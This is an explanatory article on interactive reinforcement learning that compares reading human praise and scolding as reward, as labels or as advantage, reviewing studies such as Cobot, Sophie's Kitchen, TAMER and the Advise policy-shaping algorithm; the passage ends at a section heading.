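# Interpreting human feedback as policy-dependent signals instead of reward

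## What praise or scolding can mean to a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns those rewards. In some systems a person, called the trainer, takes the rule's place. The trainer watches the agent and responds to what it just did with a positive or negative signal, such as a button press, a word of praise or a mark on a sliding scale. Researchers call these signals evaluative feedback. Much of their appeal is that they contain no demonstration or instruction. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the trainer only has to judge the agent's performance and need not be an expert at the task.

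An algorithm cannot learn from praise and scolding without some assumption about what they mean. Praise could be a reward for the agent to maximize, a label marking the action as correct, or a comment on progress, meaning that the action was better than what the agent had been doing. A trainer who comments on progress will praise a mediocre action from a poor agent and scold the same action from a capable one. Such feedback is policy-dependent because it changes with the agent's policy, its current rule for choosing actions. A 2017 paper reported evidence from an experiment with a virtual dog that people do give feedback this way, and introduced COACH, an algorithm that learns from it.

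### A dog, a house and a garden

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk to the house along a path and stay out of the garden. The virtual yard is three tiles by three. Fido starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are garden. Adding a column of paving down the left side makes room for a detour. The yard is then three tiles high and four wide, and Fido starts on the bottom row, second tile from the left, with the garden immediately to his right.

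The dog has three possible moves from the starting tile. A step up begins the direct four-step path to the house (up, up, right, right). A step left begins a detour around the edge, which avoids the garden but takes six steps. A step right tramples the garden. The trainer can use only treats and scolding to teach the dog the difference between these moves.

Researchers describe problems like this one with a standard model, the Markov decision process. A state, s, is the agent's situation, which for the dog is the tile it is standing on. An action, a, is something the agent can do there, such as step left. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so if the dog goes right from the start, into the garden, nine times out of ten, π(start, right) = 0.9. The trainer wants the dog to end up with a target policy, π*, under which it takes the direct path.

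We can also put numbers on what the trainer cares about. Suppose the dog earns 5 points for reaching the house, and loses half a point for every step and a further point for every garden tile it enters. The total points for a single action are the task reward, R(s, a). The dog never sees this reward, only treats and scolding, so what it can learn about the task depends on how they relate to the reward.

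The return is the sum of task rewards from a given moment to the end of the walk. The direct path returns 5 − 2 = 3, and the detour returns 5 − 3 = 2. The best route that starts through the garden takes four steps and crosses two garden tiles, so it returns 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. Many tasks also use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the three routes return about 1.9, 0.6 and 0, so their ranking stays the same but the gaps between them change. Since every walk here ends at the house, we can safely set γ = 1 and keep the whole numbers.

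Two more quantities look ahead from where the dog stands. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the dog takes action a in state s and follows its own policy after that. The state value, V(s), is the return to expect if the dog simply follows its policy from s onwards. V is therefore an average of the Q values, weighted by how often the dog takes each action:

V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a), summing over the actions a.

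*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) uses honey to distinguish reward from value. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, whereas opening the jar has value only because it leads to eating the honey. In the yard, the first step up and the first step left each lose half a point, but the step up has a higher value because it ends closer to the house.

Value also depends on the dog's habits. The figures of 3, 2 and 1 assume that the dog behaves perfectly once it has left the starting tile. If the dog instead goes up one tile and then always cuts the corner through the garden, its walk still takes four steps but crosses one garden tile, so the first step up is worth only 2, the same as the detour.

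The advantage of an action compares it with the dog's usual conduct:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage is positive when an action is better than what the dog would do on average in that situation, and negative when it is worse.

### Three interpretations of one treat

A trainer may use feedback in any of several ways, and nobody knows in advance which, so *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for three of them, each defining the feedback f on an action.

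Under the reward interpretation, feedback is a fixed quantity whose sum over time the agent should maximize. In the simplest case, f = R(s, a). Under the label interpretation, feedback indicates, with some error rate, whether the action belongs to the target policy, so f is 1 if the action matches π* and 0 otherwise. Other versions use praise and scolding for the two cases. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes feedback as "a label on the optimality of actions". Under the advantage interpretation, feedback indicates how much better or worse the action is than the agent's current behaviour, so f = A(s, a).

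Now let the dog step left, onto the detour. The three interpretations give the trainer three different instructions.

| First step | Feedback as reward | Feedback as label | Feedback as advantage: dog always tramples | Feedback as advantage: dog always detours | Feedback as advantage: dog always goes direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (direct path) | −0.5 | right | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Left (detour) | −0.5 | wrong | +1 | 0 | −1 |
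| Right (garden) | −1.5 | wrong | 0 | −1 | −2 |

If the trainer gives the task reward, the detour earns the same as the direct path at this step. The two extra steps show up only in the total, so the dog has to add up the rewards for the whole walk to discover them. If the trainer labels actions as right or wrong, the detour counts as a mistake just like trampling the flowers, with no partial credit for sparing them. If the trainer's feedback is the advantage, the trainer may praise, ignore or scold the detour, depending on how the dog currently behaves.

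When a perfectly trained dog walks the direct path once, the feedback totals 3 if it is reward, four "rights" out of four if it is labels, and zero if it is advantage. A trainer's silence at the end of training could therefore mean that the dog is earning no reward, or that it has nothing left to improve.

These interpretations often can't be told apart. Ho, Cushman and colleagues observe that when a task is a single choice, such as pressing one lever once, the trainer's treats could be either incentives or signals. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) notes that an agent that gives too little weight to future feedback will also choose the same action whether it takes praise as reward or as a sign that the action was correct, because it picks whatever earns the best immediate response. Telling reward from label requires a task with several steps and an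 agent that looks ahead, and telling either from advantage requires the agent's behaviour to change while the trainer watches.

### How the same step earns praise and then a scolding

The advantage columns follow from a short symbolic argument by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They take a state with a best, a middle and a worst action, and assume that the agent already behaves optimally everywhere else. The starting tile is such a state, with actions worth 1, 2 and 3.

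If a dog always tramples the garden, its average is the value of trampling, so V = 1 and the detour has advantage 2 − 1 = +1. The trainer should praise the detour, although it is not the behaviour the trainer wants in the end. Once the dog has settled into the detour, V = 2 and the detour has advantage 2 − 2 = 0, so the trainer has no reason to praise or scold it. When the dog has learned the direct path, V = 3 and the detour has advantage 2 − 3 = −1, so the trainer should now scold the dog for taking it.

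Suppose the dog takes the direct path with probability p and otherwise tramples the garden. Then V = 1 + 2p, and the advantage of the detour is 1 − 2p. This advantage falls steadily from +1 to −1 as p rises from 0 to 1, passing through zero at p = 1/2. The dog never takes the detour, so the right response to it changes only because the dog's alternatives get better on average. Over the same range, the advantage of the direct path falls from +2 to 0, so praise for the correct action fades to nothing as the dog becomes reliable.

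Animal trainers would recognize both patterns. In successive approximation, they praise an imperfect improvement at first, then scold it once the animal can do better. (MacGlashan and colleagues call this "policy shaping", which is confusing because Griffith and colleagues had already used that name for a way of building algorithms.) In tapering, they gradually give less feedback as the animal masters the behaviour. Both patterns follow from the arithmetic of advantage without any further assumption, which is the main theoretical argument for the interpretation. Tapering alone is weak support, though, since a tired trainer would also give less feedback.

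To give exact advantage feedback, a trainer would have to know the dog's policy, which nobody can observe directly. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that the trainer estimates it by watching the dog. Strictly speaking, then, the feedback depends on the trainer's estimate of the policy, which can be out of date. A trainer who still thinks of the dog as a habitual trampler will give the detour +1, even if the dog now takes the direct path half the time and should get 0.

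### Why shifting feedback cannot serve as a reward

MacGlashan and colleagues state that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use human feedback as its reward only if the feedback is stationary and the trainer intends it as something to maximize. Feedback is stationary if the quantity it represents stays the same over time, so early and late data describe the same thing.

Feedback that labels each step right or wrong stays the same throughout training. The detour is "wrong" on the first day and on the last. But a dog that tries to collect as much of this feedback as possible can still learn the wrong behavior. Suppose the trainer gives one treat for each correct step and nothing for a wrong one. The direct path earns four treats, and then the walk ends at the house. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back earns a treat every second step for as long as it likes. This is a positive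 reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in feedback. A learner that reads the treats as labels has no reason to pace, because a second treat for the same step only confirms the first.

Advantage feedback fails on both counts. Suppose a log records each action and the feedback it received. Early on, the dog tramples the garden as usual and gets 0. At the end, it takes the direct path as usual and also gets 0. If these entries are read as rewards, the worst action and the best action look equally good. The entries for the detour are misleading too. If the dog tried it eight times while it still trampled the garden and twice after it had learned the direct path, the average is +0.6. If the counts are reversed, the average is −0.6. The average depends on when the dog tried the detour rather than how good the detour is.

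A longer log would not help either, because the dog's own learning causes the drift. Each improvement in its behaviour changes V, which changes every later piece of feedback. More data would help with an ordinary noisy reward, because the errors cancel and the average approaches the true reward.

Feedback can change even when the trainer is consistent. In the example, the target policy, the trainer's formula, and the points for the house, steps and flowers stay the same from the first walk to the last, and only the dog's behavior changes. The feedback is a fixed function of the state, the action and the dog's current policy, but a reward function R(s, a) leaves out the policy. An algorithm that ignores the policy has to treat the difference between early praise and late scolding as noise, even though that difference is information about how much the dog has improved.

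## 2001 to 2012: feedback used as reward, and early signs that trainers did not supply one

A programmer can adapt a reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn from praise and scolding by replacing the reward with the trainer's signal. The earliest systems worked this way, and their builders took for granted that feedback was a reward. They soon noticed that trainers did not behave like a reward function. Some trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and others praised actions the agent had not yet taken.

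### Cobot and the users who went quiet

Cobot was a program that appeared as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chatted in shared rooms. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lists it among the first reinforcement-learning systems with a person in the loop. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), a manuscript submitted to a 2001 conference, describes Cobot's training from May to October 2000.

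The original Cobot only responded to users. The new version also acted unprompted, choosing among nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, open a conversation about sport or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It could also start either of two kinds of "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which one user announces a feeling and everyone who shares it joins in.

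Any user could train Cobot by typing a reward or punish command. Cobot also counted gestures that users already made to each other, such as hugging and spanking, but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier situations and actions, as it would with any reward. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want those users to dictate how Cobot treated everyone else.

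Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose them with probability 0.99. A second dedicated trainer, "User S", preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each user's taste whenever that user was present.

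Yet Cobot's average reward fell as training went on, which by the usual measure meant it was getting worse. The total amount of feedback, ignoring its sign, fell too, so users had not simply switched from praise to punishment. Both measures also fell for Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned well. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that tastes change, and LambdaMOO users valued novelty so highly that a popular feature could come to irritate them. The other is that users who were satisfied with Cobot's behaviour saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake.

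The second explanation is tapering, which advantage feedback would also produce. If Cobot had followed User M's learned policy on its own, choosing a roll call 99 times out of 100, the advantage of a roll call would have been one hundredth of the gap between its value and that of the alternatives, so User M would have had little reason to praise it. But a bored trainer would also have stopped giving feedback, and researchers could not rerun five months in a live chat room to find out which had happened.

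User O's feedback to Cobot shows how a dependence on past behaviour can look like an ordinary preference. User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had been several in a row or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot could learn this because its designers had included recent roll calls in the state. Without that information, User O would have appeared to reward and punish the same action in the same state at random.

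### A kitchen in which trainers gave hints

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, and Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, directly studied the problem that Cobot's designers had met while building something else. They asked whether the reward people give is compatible with the reward that reinforcement learning expects. They built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. The robot must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

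The robot used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every state. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The trainer supplied the reward by dragging a mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The game added a reward of −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. Trainers could also click on an object to say that a message was about that object. The algorithm treated these messages like any others, but the researchers included the option to find out what trainers meant by their feedback.

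In the 2006 study, 18 people trained the robot for as long as they liked and were paid $5 to $10 depending on how well it could bake afterwards. All but one succeeded. The researchers had told them that their messages were feedback, but many used them as hints. For eight of them, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the last object the robot had used. Fifteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which Thomaz and colleagues read as an attempt to get the robot to pick it up.

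Hints about what to do next fit none of the three interpretations, since reward, label and advantage all attach feedback to something the agent has already done. A Q-learning robot praised for the tray on the shelf credits the praise to its last action, which may have been useless. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish guidance, which informs the agent about future actions, from feedback, which informs it about past ones. They credit Thomaz with popularizing the term "guidance".

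The participants' messages were also mostly positive, at 69.8% on average. Most participants already sent more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped sending negative messages because the robot did not visibly react to them.

Under the advantage interpretation, praise and scolding should balance in total size, though not necessarily in number, because V is the agent's own average and the advantages of the actions it takes always average out to zero. Suppose the dog in the yard walks directly to the house 70% of the time and otherwise tramples the garden. The direct path has an advantage of +0.6 and trampling has −1.4, so the trainer would praise the dog seven times in ten, and total praise would still equal total scolding.

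The positive bias early in training is harder to explain this way. An agent that chooses at random among five moves, only one of which helps, should receive four mildly negative signals for every strongly positive one. Trainers could still give mostly positive feedback if they ignored small mistakes. Excess praise is also a problem for the reward interpretation, because it makes positive reward cycles more likely.

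Thomaz and colleagues knew of the Cobot results and expected feedback to decline over the session, but the ratio of messages to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, until many participants were giving about one message per action. The average was 0.77. In interviews, participants reported realising at some point that their feedback was helping, and then giving more of it. Many stopped sending object messages after noticing that these had no special effect. Trainers were adjusting their feedback to what they believed about the learner, and a fixed reward function cannot represent that adjustment.

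The team planned later versions of the game with a separate button for guidance and a robot that tried to undo its last action after a negative message. According to the project's MIT Media Lab web page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, agents designed around these teaching habits learned more quickly and effectively.

### TAMER and the moving target

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) treats feedback as a judgment of an action rather than as a reward to add up. Its framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to work them out again. TAMER also assumes that the trainer's feedback follows a function H(s, a) of state and action, and the agent learns an estimate of it, Ĥ. Whenever the trainer responds, the program compares the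 response with Ĥ's prediction for the recent action and corrects Ĥ by a fraction of the error, which is ordinary regression. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in its current state, without adding up predicted feedback for later actions. If the trainer gives no feedback, the program leaves Ĥ unchanged, because the trainer may be distracted, or may be satisfied and have stopped training.

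Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) report in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that TAMER agents learned Tetris quickly, clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of players by selection, played at random until game 500, although it eventually cleared over 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. They also note that trainers seldom have a single policy in mind. Trainers accept any policy that is good enough, and the range they accept may widen when they get bored or shrink when the agent does better than expected.

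Knox and Stone suspected that H was "a moving target", because trainers would expect more for the same praise as the agent improved. They cited Cobot as partial evidence but said they had not tested the idea. As a precaution, they recommended learning methods that can follow a changing function by updating a little with each new example. This helps only with actions the agent keeps taking. The estimate for an abandoned action stays roughly where the old feedback left it, which is one way a TAMER agent can unlearn good behaviour.

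### An agent that played worse when its trainer went quiet

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tried to control the amount of feedback directly. They likened a trainer's signal to a noisy sample of the expected return, which makes it closer to the action value Q than to the reward R. If the agent's policy stayed fixed, the difference between Q and advantage would not matter to TAMER, since the two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state. As the agent improves, however, the advantage of a good action shrinks while its Q need not change.

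The trainers, students at the University of Texas at Austin, taught TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for positive feedback and another for negative feedback on where the agent had placed each piece. In the first experiment, 27 trainers knew that the agent was learning from them, and 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording. The researchers' leading hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned to play. The data favoured no difference by more than four to one on both measures, with Bayes factors of 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance.

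The experiment therefore provides no evidence that feeling the job is done makes teachers stop giving feedback sooner than critics. It leaves open whether feedback in both groups depended on how well the agent was playing.

In the second experiment, 19 trainers taught an agent that always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback. Another 30 taught an agent that chose worse placements when the trainer's recent feedback became less frequent. A third group of 30 controlled for the effect of bad play in general. Each agent in this group varied its play according to the feedback record of a trainer in the second group, so its lapses were unrelated to its own trainer's behavior. The researchers expected the second group to give the most feedback and train the best agents.

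Neither prediction held in the full sample. The frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, and the agents that always played their best learned significantly more than those in either other group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The researchers then narrowed the analysis to trainers whose agents reached a steady average of more than ten lines a game, reasoning that bad play is only noticeable in an agent that can play well. Among these trainers, the agents that responded to silence with worse play received more feedback than the agents that always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

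Knox and colleagues conclude that they established the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, but their data do not justify that much confidence. The narrower analysis kept 16 of the 19 trainers in the always-best group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other two, because it also dropped trainers whose matched partner had failed. Selecting trainers by their agents' performance may also have selected the most diligent trainers, and the selection was much stricter in the groups where feedback appeared to rise.

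The study also confirmed the positive bias, this time by size, with total praise outweighing total scolding in every condition of both experiments. Exact advantage feedback should average zero, so it cannot explain this surplus. A trainer whose picture of the agent lags behind its progress would fit the result better, because the trainer would judge each action against an older, worse policy, and the average would be positive as long as the agent kept improving. Trainers trying to encourage the agent would produce the same surplus.

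### Satisfied or tired

By 2012, researchers had found that people's feedback declined over time in a chat room, increased in a simulated kitchen, and changed little, if at all, when an agent deliberately played Tetris badly. Fatigue or boredom could explain the decline in feedback to Cobot, the chat-room agent. The increase in the kitchen is evidence against fatigue as a general explanation, but a single paid session is a weak test of how people behave over five months.

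The advantage interpretation can account for feedback that rises or falls as the agent learns. For the dog that takes the direct path with probability p and otherwise tramples the garden, the average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is 4p(1 − p). This is 0.36 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5, and 0.36 again at p = 0.9. A trainer who follows advantage would respond more strongly as a poor agent begins to vary its behaviour, and less strongly as it approaches mastery. Because the interpretation allows feedback to rise or fall, observing either gives it little support.

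A better test would observe trainers as a capable agent gets worse. A tired trainer should stay quiet, while one who had stopped because the agent was doing well should start responding again. The Tetris experiment came closest to this, but its agents' actions changed along with their past performance, and a trainer can scold a badly placed block without comparing it to earlier play. To isolate the effect of earlier behaviour, an experimenter has to show trainers the same action in the same state after different histories and check whether praise turns into scolding, because fatigue would not give trainers a reason to scold.

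## 2013 to 2015: policy shaping reads feedback as labels of the right action

TAMER treated a trainer's signal as a judgment of one action and learned to predict its numerical value. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping, which keeps only the signal's sign. In their algorithm, Advise, each signal labels an action "right" or "wrong", and the agent counts these labels to estimate how likely each action is to be the one the trainer wants.

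Policy shaping was meant to fix a practical problem with earlier systems, which turned feedback into reward. Someone had to decide by hand how many points "yes, that's right" was worth, and the answer differed from task to task. If the number is too small, feedback has little effect next to the task's own rewards, and if it is too large, a few mistaken signals can outweigh everything the agent has learned for itself. Treating feedback as a label avoids this problem because a label has no size to choose.

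Unlike the dog in the yard, an Advise agent also receives ordinary rewards from its environment, and the trainer's labels speed up its learning.

### From labels to probabilities

Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right action but that the agent may receive a different label from the one the trainer intended. A label agrees with the optimal policy with probability C, which they call consistency. The trainer responds to an action with probability L, the likelihood of feedback. If the trainer doesn't respond, the agent's label counts don't change.

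Suppose that an action in some state has collected r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of that record is proportional to C^r × (1 − C)^w. If the action is not optimal, every "right" was an error and every "wrong" was correct, so the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r × C^w. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, divides the probability under "optimal" by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = r − w:

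P(a is optimal in s) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, a single "right" gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right. Two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and three give 0.98. Ten "rights" and eight "wrongs" also give 0.94, because the formula uses only the difference between the two counts. When C = 0.5, the formula always gives 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from the feedback. A trainer with C below 0.5 is wrong more often than right, so the formula treats praise as evidence against an action.

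This formula considers each action alone and allows several actions in a state to be optimal. Griffith and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind, so praise for one action is also evidence against the others. The probability that a is the intended action is then proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Dividing by the total over all the actions in the state gives the feedback policy, πF(s, a), in which each action's probability is proportional to its weight, (C / (1 − C))^Δ. With C = 0.8, every extra "right" multiplies an action's weight by four. Suppose the trainer has labelled the dog's step up "right" twice and its steps left and right "wrong" once each. The weights are 16, 1/4 and 1/4, so the feedback policy chooses the step up with probability 0.97.

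The agent must still combine these labels with what it has learned from reward. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action instead of a single estimate. By drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often each action comes out on top, the agent estimates the probability that each action is optimal. This is its reward-based policy, πR(s, a). The agent then multiplies the two policies and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

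π(s, a) ∝ πR(s, a) × πF(s, a).

Multiplication is the Bayes-optimal way to combine two conditionally independent sources of evidence, meaning sources whose errors do not predict each other once the truth is fixed.

Suppose Pac-Man can go up or down in some state. The trainer has labelled "up" right twice and has never commented on "down", and C = 0.8. The feedback policy then gives "up" a probability of 0.941 and "down" 0.059. If the policy learned from rewards so far gives "up" 0.3 and "down" 0.7, the products are 0.3 × 0.941 = 0.282 and 0.7 × 0.059 = 0.041. Dividing 0.282 by their sum gives the merged policy a probability of 0.87 for "up", so the two labels have reversed the agent's preference.

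This result depends on assuming a single optimal action. If the agent applied the one-action formula to "up" and "down" separately, "down", which has no labels, would score 0.5 instead of 0.06. The products would be 0.282 for "up" and 0.35 for "down", so the merged probability of "up" would be 0.45 and the agent would still prefer "down". Readers of the survey by Zhang and colleagues can easily miss this difference, because its account of Advise includes only the one-action formula.

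A reviewer of the paper objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy's probabilities already reflect its uncertainty. When the trainer is unreliable, with C near 0.5, the feedback policy is nearly flat and leaves the reward-based policy almost unchanged. Likewise, a few labels have little effect on a reward-based policy that is already confident. If the agent's experience had given "up" a probability of 0.001, the same two labels would have raised it only to 0.016.

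### Simulated trainers in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer, which let them set L and C exactly. They used small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating both, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it and 1 for each step. In Frogger, the agent crossed a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The 500-point reward, the 500-point penalty and the loss per step were the same as in Pac-Man.

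Before the experiments, a person labelled the best action in every state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the environment reward for all but one of them. This changed the game to fit the assumption of a single optimal action, so the experiments cannot show how well that assumption holds.

The three rival methods all converted a "right" into a positive number and a "wrong" into its negative. Reward Shaping, the traditional approach, added this number to the reward from the game. Action Biasing left the reward unchanged and added the number to the action's estimated value when the agent was choosing what to do. Control Sharing sometimes used the action the trainer favoured and otherwise let the agent choose. Knox and Stone had found Action Biasing and Control Sharing to be the best of eight ways to combine a trainer's feedback with a task reward.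 In each method, a further weight controlled the trainer's influence, rising whenever feedback arrived and decaying at every other step.

Each learning curve covered 300 games and averaged 500 runs. The researchers scored each method by its cumulative reward relative to Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of zero means the method did no better than learning without a trainer, and a negative score means it did worse.

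| Method | Pac-Man, every action labelled, always correctly | Frogger, same labels | Pac-Man, half of actions labelled, 80% correctly | Frogger, same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

With perfect labels, Advise led by a wide margin. With fewer and less reliable labels it still led in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it did worse than both Action Biasing and Reward Shaping. Griffith and colleagues also tested always-correct labels on only one action in ten, and labels on every action that were correct just 55% of the time. In these harsher conditions Advise scored between −0.01 and 0.21, so it never did much worse than an agent without a trainer, while Control Sharing fell as low as −2.87. Advise had the best average in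 six of the eight tests and Action Biasing in the other two.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect. The researchers gave it the true value of C in every condition, but tuned the rival methods only once, for perfect labels. When they later varied the size of the reward in Action Biasing, a large value worked well for labels that were 80% correct, but the best value for labels that were 55% correct was zero, which means ignoring the trainer. Retuning would therefore have helped the rival methods in the harsher conditions. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that having to retune is the weakness. Knowing C would not have been enough to set the rival methods' parameters, which also depend on the size of the task.

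They supported the last point with a larger Frogger, a six-by-six grid with four cars. The simulated trainer labelled half of the agent's actions, 80% of them correctly, across 33,360 states. With all settings unchanged, Advise still learned faster than the agent without a trainer over 50,000 games, while the three rival methods did almost no better than that agent. Their weights had been set for a task that took a few hundred games, so the trainer's influence faded long before the agent had learned the larger one.

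Even in the sparsest condition, one in ten actions received a label, whereas Cobot's users responded to about one in twenty. One reviewer had asked for tests with feedback on fewer than 1% of actions.

A human trainer's consistency, C, is unknown, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of it. The simulated trainer labelled half of the actions and had a true consistency of 0.8, while the agent assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. Assuming 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit of the feedback, because two "right" labels then raise the probability that an action is right only to 0.60, compared with 0.94 when the agent assumes 0.8.

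The agent learned faster when it assumed a consistency of 1.0, meaning that the trainer is never wrong, than when it used the correct value, although the researchers warn that this is not a general rule. An agent that makes this assumption will rule out an action after one mistaken "wrong", unless it has equally strong evidence against the alternatives. It then stops trying that action, so the trainer can't correct the mistake. In these games, the benefit of learning quickly from mostly correct labels outweighed the occasional permanent error. The danger is greater when labels are scarce, because a mistaken label may be the only one the agent ever gets for that state.

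### Twenty-six people judge recorded games

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers recruited on campus. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised giving feedback on one video, and then judged two more five-minute videos, each on a different board. The experimenters had made the videos by playing the game themselves, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. Pac-Man paused after each move so that the volunteer could press one key for "correct" or another for "bad". Because of the pause, the experimenters did not have to work out which action a late signal referred to, a problem Griffith and colleagues had left for later.

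The researchers then gave each person's labels to a Q-learning agent as a fixed dataset and let it play 1,000 games. They set C to 0.7 for everyone. They also applied the one-action formula to each action separately, which allows several actions in a state to be good but gives each label less weight. They measured the average score over the 1,000 games because the agent eventually learned both boards with or without help.

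For comparison, a simulated trainer judged the same videos. It had learned one policy that always won, and it labelled a move "right" if that policy would have made it and "wrong" otherwise. It gave no label to state-action pairs that had not come up while it was learning.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
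| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to give good labels, but not as good as the simulated trainer's. The people's labels were better. The simulated trainer marked some moves "wrong" only because they belonged to a different way of winning, and people approved of those moves. This shows that people can outperform a trainer that accepts only one way of winning, which is easier than outperforming one that recognises every good move.

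For people without instructions, the published margins of error are about ±1 point on the first board and ±4 on the second. These margins are too narrow because the calculation treats 780 learning runs as separate observations, although the labels came from only 26 people. Counting each person once could widen the margins to at most about ±6 and ±22. These people led the simulated trainer by 18 and 41 points, more than the wider margins, so the main result still holds.

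The volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves on average, and Cederborg and colleagues tried to find out what this silence meant. After the first round, they told 13 people that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The volunteers then judged mirror images of the two videos, so that they saw the same moves without recognising them. Labels from people who thought silence meant approval were less useful and lost their advantage over the simulated trainer.

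The researchers also found that treating every unlabelled move as "good" helped the agent learn, even when volunteers had been told that silence would count as criticism. Reading silence as approval would have helped whatever the volunteers meant by it, because the moves in the videos were better than most of the alternatives. The experimenters had played reasonably well, while an agent choosing at random almost always dies. When the researchers labelled every move in the videos "good", without any human judgment, the agent learned significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad". The result therefore doesn't show that people who say nothing are usually satisfied. Other researchers were already building algorithms that estimate what a particular trainer means by silence.

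Advise also treats each label as independent evidence, an assumption that looks doubtful when the trainer is a person. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If C = 0.7 and the trainer makes the same mistake three times, Advise gives a bad action a 0.93 probability of being good, although the three labels reflect only one misjudgment.

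They concluded that the algorithm's assumptions about people were reasonable. Their data partly support this, since people's labels were accurate enough to help even an agent that assumed 30% of them were wrong. But the volunteers judged recorded games and never saw an agent improve, so the experiment could not show whether they would have judged the same move differently as the agent got better.

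### Why counting labels does not reward going in circles

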